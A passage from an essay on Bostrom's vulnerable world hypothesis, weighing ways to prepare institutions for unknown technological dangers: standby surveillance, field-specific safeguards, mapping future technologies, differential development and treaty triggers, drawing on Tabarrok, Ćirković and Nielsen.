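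Nobody can yet tell how much danger these measures have removed. The paused training might have been harmless, and the incident channel has not been used in a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the measures work, because the models may not yet have been capable of causing one.

The incidents of 2026 had most of the features of a useful warning shot. People survived them, investigators traced the cause, and it was easy to see that more capable systems could do worse. The companies reacted within weeks. But legislators in Europe, California and New York had all passed their laws before July 2026. Although they deserve credit for acting before a disaster, those laws are not evidence of how quickly legislatures will respond to the incidents.

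## Can institutions be prepared before the danger is known?

Institutions that may respond too slowly to a sudden danger can start earlier, but then they have to prepare without knowing what the danger will be. Bostrom, Ćirković and Nielsen each suggest ways to do this. Governments have also tried agreeing in advance on what they will do if events cross a stated threshold.

| Preparation | Vulnerabilities it could cover | Time it could save | Main risk |
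|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance on standby | Type 1, some of Type 2b | Years of construction | Tyranny |
| Safeguards in particular fields | Parts of Type 1 and Type 2a | Months or years, within those fields | The danger comes from another field |
| A map of future technologies | Possibly all four types | Earlier recognition, not a faster response | The map helps attackers |
| Faster work on protection | Types 1 and 2b, sometimes the others | Years of research | "Protective" inventions that make attack easier |
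| Agreements with a trigger | Any type for which governments can define a trigger | Years of negotiation | A trigger that works too late or in the wrong case |

### Surveillance on standby

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious scenes to an officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them. Other officials monitor the officers.

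Bostrom's figure of $140 per person per year is an assumption about how far prices might fall, not an estimate of what the system would cost. For 8.3 billion people it comes to about $1.2 trillion a year, just under 1 per cent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion and less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. He thinks the system could even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

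The number of officers needed would depend heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose it raises one per person per year, and an officer needs five minutes to dismiss it. Eight billion people would then require about 370,000 full-time officers. At one false alarm per person per day, they would require about 135 million. Even if none of the budget went to equipment, it would provide only about $8,300 per officer.

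Bostrom suggests that states could build such a system in advance and use very little of it at first, because it would take years to build. Even while mostly unused, it would remove one part of the semi-anarchic default condition.

A standby system would save less time than this suggests if it were completely idle. States could switch it on within hours only if people already wore the tags and officers had already practised. Many faults appear only when a system is in real use, yet this one would have to be almost perfectly reliable from the first day. If it kept no recordings before the alarm, it would also miss attackers who had already finished preparing.

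Bostrom admits that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there if worse people took power.

Something similar has happened with much simpler systems. In the 1930s, Dutch officials built an unusually complete population register, which recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister. They activated wiretapping software that the manufacturer had built into the telephone exchanges for lawful use. The phone company was not using the software.

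Bostrom's proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose there are five bodies, and each has a 10 per cent chance of consenting when it should refuse and the same chance of failing to consent in a real emergency. If all five must agree, the chance of wrongful use is only 1 in 100,000, but the system will start in an emergency only 59 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, it will start 99 per cent of the time, but the chance of wrongful use rises to about 0.9 per cent.

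The calculation assumes that the five bodies decide independently, which they would no longer do if one party appointed them all. Bostrom leaves open how likely such a design is to work in practice. He adds that even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other governments to copy it without the democratic safeguards. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He has sketched an alternative, "provably beneficial surveillance", but describes it as speculative.

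### Tabarrok on the global state

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government that had to stay in power for centuries would have reasons to crush dissent and find scapegoats. It might also hold back harmless inventions, because new industries give power to new people, as trade did in feudal Europe.

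Tabarrok also expects such a state to seek out black balls, because it would want weapons that nobody else had. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a country tried to rearm. The panopticon would need AI that watched everyone on Earth and could send armed police after them, which Tabarrok considers an enormous risk in itself.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. A world government might have prevented the Mongol conquests, since they were wars between separate peoples. The Cambodian case is more worrying, because the killing ended when Vietnam invaded, and a world state would have no neighbours to overthrow it. Tabarrok also argues against something more extreme than Bostrom requires. Bostrom would accept a robust system of cooperation between states, with powers limited to problems that could devastate civilization.

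Tabarrok's best argument is that a government able to solve a problem may still choose not to. Many governments could tax carbon but subsidize fossil fuels instead, and a larger state could spread the cost of such favours over more people. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to an arms race becomes "trivial", because the authority forbids states to use the weapon. That is true by definition if "effective" means that the authority reliably does so. Tabarrok argues that nobody knows how to build such an authority, so people could create a world state, accept all its dangers and still not get the protection they wanted.

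Bostrom partly anticipates the fear of murderous governments. In a footnote, he treats regimes that kill much of their own population as a possible Type 2a vulnerability. The risk of revolt and economic collapse usually makes this a bad strategy for a ruler, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He adds that these technologies might also remove much of the motive, because the ruler could stay in power without mass killing and could easily feed everyone.

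His main reply is that refusing to build anything also risks tyranny. If a terrifying danger appears, governments may rush to build a far worse system. A careful project begun in calmer times could pre-empt it. If the careful project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in tyranny and the crisis project has a 50 per cent chance, the careful project lowers the total risk of tyranny only if the chance of such a crisis is above 20 per cent.

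Even then, the calculation depends on the careful project replacing the reckless one. Frightened governments might instead remove the safeguards from the system they already had, and the early start would have made their work easier. Bostrom says only that a calm project "might" reduce the risk, and he thinks some extra risk of tyranny could be worth accepting for protection against Type 1 threats.

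### Safeguards in particular fields

Tabarrok and Bostrom agree much more about smaller measures. Tabarrok thinks moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could bring real benefits without the dangers of a global state. Bostrom would also begin with partial solutions, and many of his examples target chokepoints in biology.

Other measures on Bostrom's list do not depend on knowing which pathogen to fear. Better air filters remove airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the disease, and hospitals with spare capacity can treat patients with new or familiar illnesses. Disease monitoring can detect a new disease sooner. He also wants research funders and ethics committees to ask whether a study would reduce the skill a bioterrorist needs. Funders and committees currently think mostly about laboratory workers, test animals and human subjects.

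For Type 2a dangers, Bostrom argues that states should use periods of relative peace to build better ways of settling their disputes, as a squirrel stores nuts while food is plentiful. This could save much time in a crisis, because rivals would already have procedures and officials they trusted. But peace also makes the work seem less urgent.

Safeguards on information are especially easy to get around. An American law of 1951 lets defence agencies order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but it does not bind someone who never applies for a patent. Bostrom thinks most scientific communities lack both the incentives and the expertise to hold back dangerous results. If one journal rejects a paper as too dangerous, the author can send it to another or post it online.

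Many of these measures would be worth having even if no black ball existed. Their main weakness is that planners have to guess where the danger will come from. A country that prepared superbly for a pathogen would be no better protected if the next black ball were an explosive that was easy to make.

### A map of black balls

Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone invents them, using a "tech tree" like the diagrams in strategy games that show which earlier inventions each new one requires. Researchers could then look for branches that lead to disaster and for protective technologies nearby. In principle, this could help with every type of vulnerability, including accidents. It could give institutions more warning, though it would not make them act faster.

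Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. The owner sees thousands of parts and doesn't know which one has failed, but a good mechanic has a compact mental map of what the main groups of parts do and which ones tend to break. Ćirković thinks it must always be possible to map technology, because engineers develop it in steps they can explain, building on existing methods. He points to "exploratory engineering", which asks what known physics would allow people to build, even if nobody can build it yet. He also describes methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations, giving more weight to the techniques that suit the problem.

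The comparison with a mechanic is too generous, because a mechanic has seen many broken cars and nobody has seen a black ball. Some say the problem is too complex. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and the mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1949 that computers had nearly reached their limits. These examples show that a hard task may turn out to be feasible. But they also show that brilliant people can badly misjudge the future of their own fields, and the map would depend on such judgements.

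False alarms are another difficulty. Tabarrok suggests that at most about one invention in 500 million is a black ball. Even if mapmakers mislabeled only one harmless invention in a million as black, they would have about 500 false alarms for every real one. Grouping inventions into branches would shorten the list, but banning a whole branch would also block many harmless inventions.

A good map might also be dangerous to publish. Ćirković does not discuss this risk, but Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase danger by producing harmful information. Nielsen compares dangerous technologies to demons in folk tales, which a person can summon by saying their true names. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude atomic bomb, but refused to describe it. Knowing that a simple way existed was enough of a clue for the physicist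 Peter Zimmerman, who worked out a design after reading the interview, though building the bomb would still have required plutonium.

Ćirković's own example from the history of the bomb supports both sides. He recalls that Leo Szilard drew inspiration from *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined nuclear war. The novel suggests that people can foresee a black ball, or something close to one, decades in advance, but Szilard's use of it shows that a warning can also help someone invent the thing it warns about.

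Mapmakers could publish only a coarse map, which would let funders avoid risky areas without showing anyone how to make a weapon. But vague warnings persuade fewer people, and scientists shut out of a field may guess the reason, as they do in "easy nukes". If governments kept the detailed map secret, they would have a list of possible weapons, and outsiders could not check whether the restrictions based on it were justified.

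### Supplying safety in advance

Differential technological development tries to change the order of inventions so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. It can shorten the response even when nobody knows the exact danger in advance. In 2020, 326 days passed between the publication of the new coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic, mainly by doing more of the research beforehand. Manufacturing and distributing the doses would still take time.

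The approach works only if people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen gives examples on which thoughtful people disagree. A missile shield looks defensive, but it may make a country more willing to strike first. Nuclear submarines carry weapons of mass destruction but also deter attack. Even a vaccine could help an aggressor who vaccinated his own side and then released the disease. How people classify a technology also depends on what they fear at the time. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could shorten the dangerous period before defences against tiny self-replicating machines were ready.

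Nielsen still sees some use for the principle, since flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk. For newer technologies, he recommends that people with different views make independent assessments and repeat them regularly. Tabarrok would rather speed up good technologies than ban bad ones, because a mistaken subsidy usually does less damage than a mistaken ban. His approach is reasonable for white and grey balls, but it offers little against a weapon for which no defence is possible.

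Bans can help even if some people break them. In 2002 Bostrom warned that a single breach could be fatal if the forbidden technology were a machine that copied itself in the wild. Nielsen replies that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also thinks public opposition to nuclear power prevented or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any formal ban, by making them too expensive to develop. Such a delay could give people time to develop other protections.

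In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up both safety and technological capability. He treats safety as something institutions supply, and asks when they supply too little. Markets supply it well when a product visibly harms its buyers. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets. He calls this process a "safety loop".

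The loop works badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over everyone. Early refrigerators sometimes leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. The market had solved the visible problem, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and governments had to deal with that by treaty. Nielsen therefore wants institutions that make collective safety profitable, such as taxes on technologies that endanger other people.

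In Nielsen's account, the worse a threat people anticipate, the better they respond. This is close to the fixed-governance objection, but Nielsen thinks present institutions are not good enough and that better ones need deliberate work. A tax on danger, for example, requires somebody to estimate the danger before the disaster. It could help against many Type 2b vulnerabilities by changing what is profitable. It would do little about the apocalyptic residual, whose members do not care about profit, though it could discourage companies from selling them the tools. It would also leave Type 2a dangers largely unaddressed, because rival governments would have to tax themselves.

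### Agreements with a trigger

Governments can save negotiating time by agreeing on a response before they need it. In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. If a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions, which largely solved the problem Baruch faced in 1946.

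Britain, France and Germany used this procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese opposition. No new resolution could have passed so quickly, or probably at all. But Iran, Russia and China refused to recognize the result, which shows that states still have to enforce the rules an automatic trigger puts in place.

The Iranian trigger depended on one government's accusation. Other triggers depend on measurements, which can set off a response that isn't needed or fail to set off one that is. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once the World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic. It did so in June 2009, and the first doses arrived that autumn. The definition of a pandemic was based on how far the virus had spread and didn't take severity into account. The disease was milder than officials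 had feared, and governments had millions of doses left over.

The pandemic bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017 had the opposite problem. If an outbreak met certain conditions, some of the investors' money would go to poor countries. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds did not pay out because too few people died in a second country. The coronavirus did not meet the conditions until the end of March 2020, three months after China first reported it. The bonds and related contracts then paid about $196 million, and the Bank abandoned plans for a second version.

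A trigger based on deaths would come too late for a pathogen that could kill billions after one release. Governments would need one based on capability, such as evidence that a student with ordinary equipment could make a certain class of pathogen. Somebody would have to test for that capability without spreading the method, and governments would have to accept the result even if it was inconvenient. They would also need protections ready in advance, since agreeing to start surveillance tomorrow would achieve little if nobody had built the system.

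### Can partial measures add up to an exit?

A critic of Bostrom might hope that many modest safeguards could together replace a panopticon. The arithmetic can look encouraging. If an attacker has to get past five independent safeguards, and each stops 90 per cent of attempts, together they stop 99.999 per cent. If 8,000 people each try once to release a deadly pathogen, the chance that none succeeds is about 92 per cent.

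The result in this example depends mostly on the safeguards being independent. If 1 per cent of the attackers find a route that avoids all five, 80 of them will get through. A single new method can open such a route, as benchtop DNA synthesizers do, and a sixth safeguard on the old route would hardly help. Protection therefore depends more on how quickly institutions notice and close new routes than on how many safeguards they already have.

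Measures that limit the damage can help even when they don't stop an attack. Suppose a pathogen would kill 30 per cent of humanity, but air filters, protective equipment and quick vaccines would prevent 60 per cent of those deaths. The pathogen would then kill 12 per cent, which is almost a billion people but below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. In Bostrom's terms, the defences would have closed the vulnerability, so civilization could survive it without leaving the default condition.

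Partial measures such as licensing, inspections and defences might together be enough to protect against a particular weapon. But targeted safeguards help against an invention that nobody has thought of only if they happen to cover it or can be changed in time. Bostrom wants a general capacity to handle the cases they would miss.
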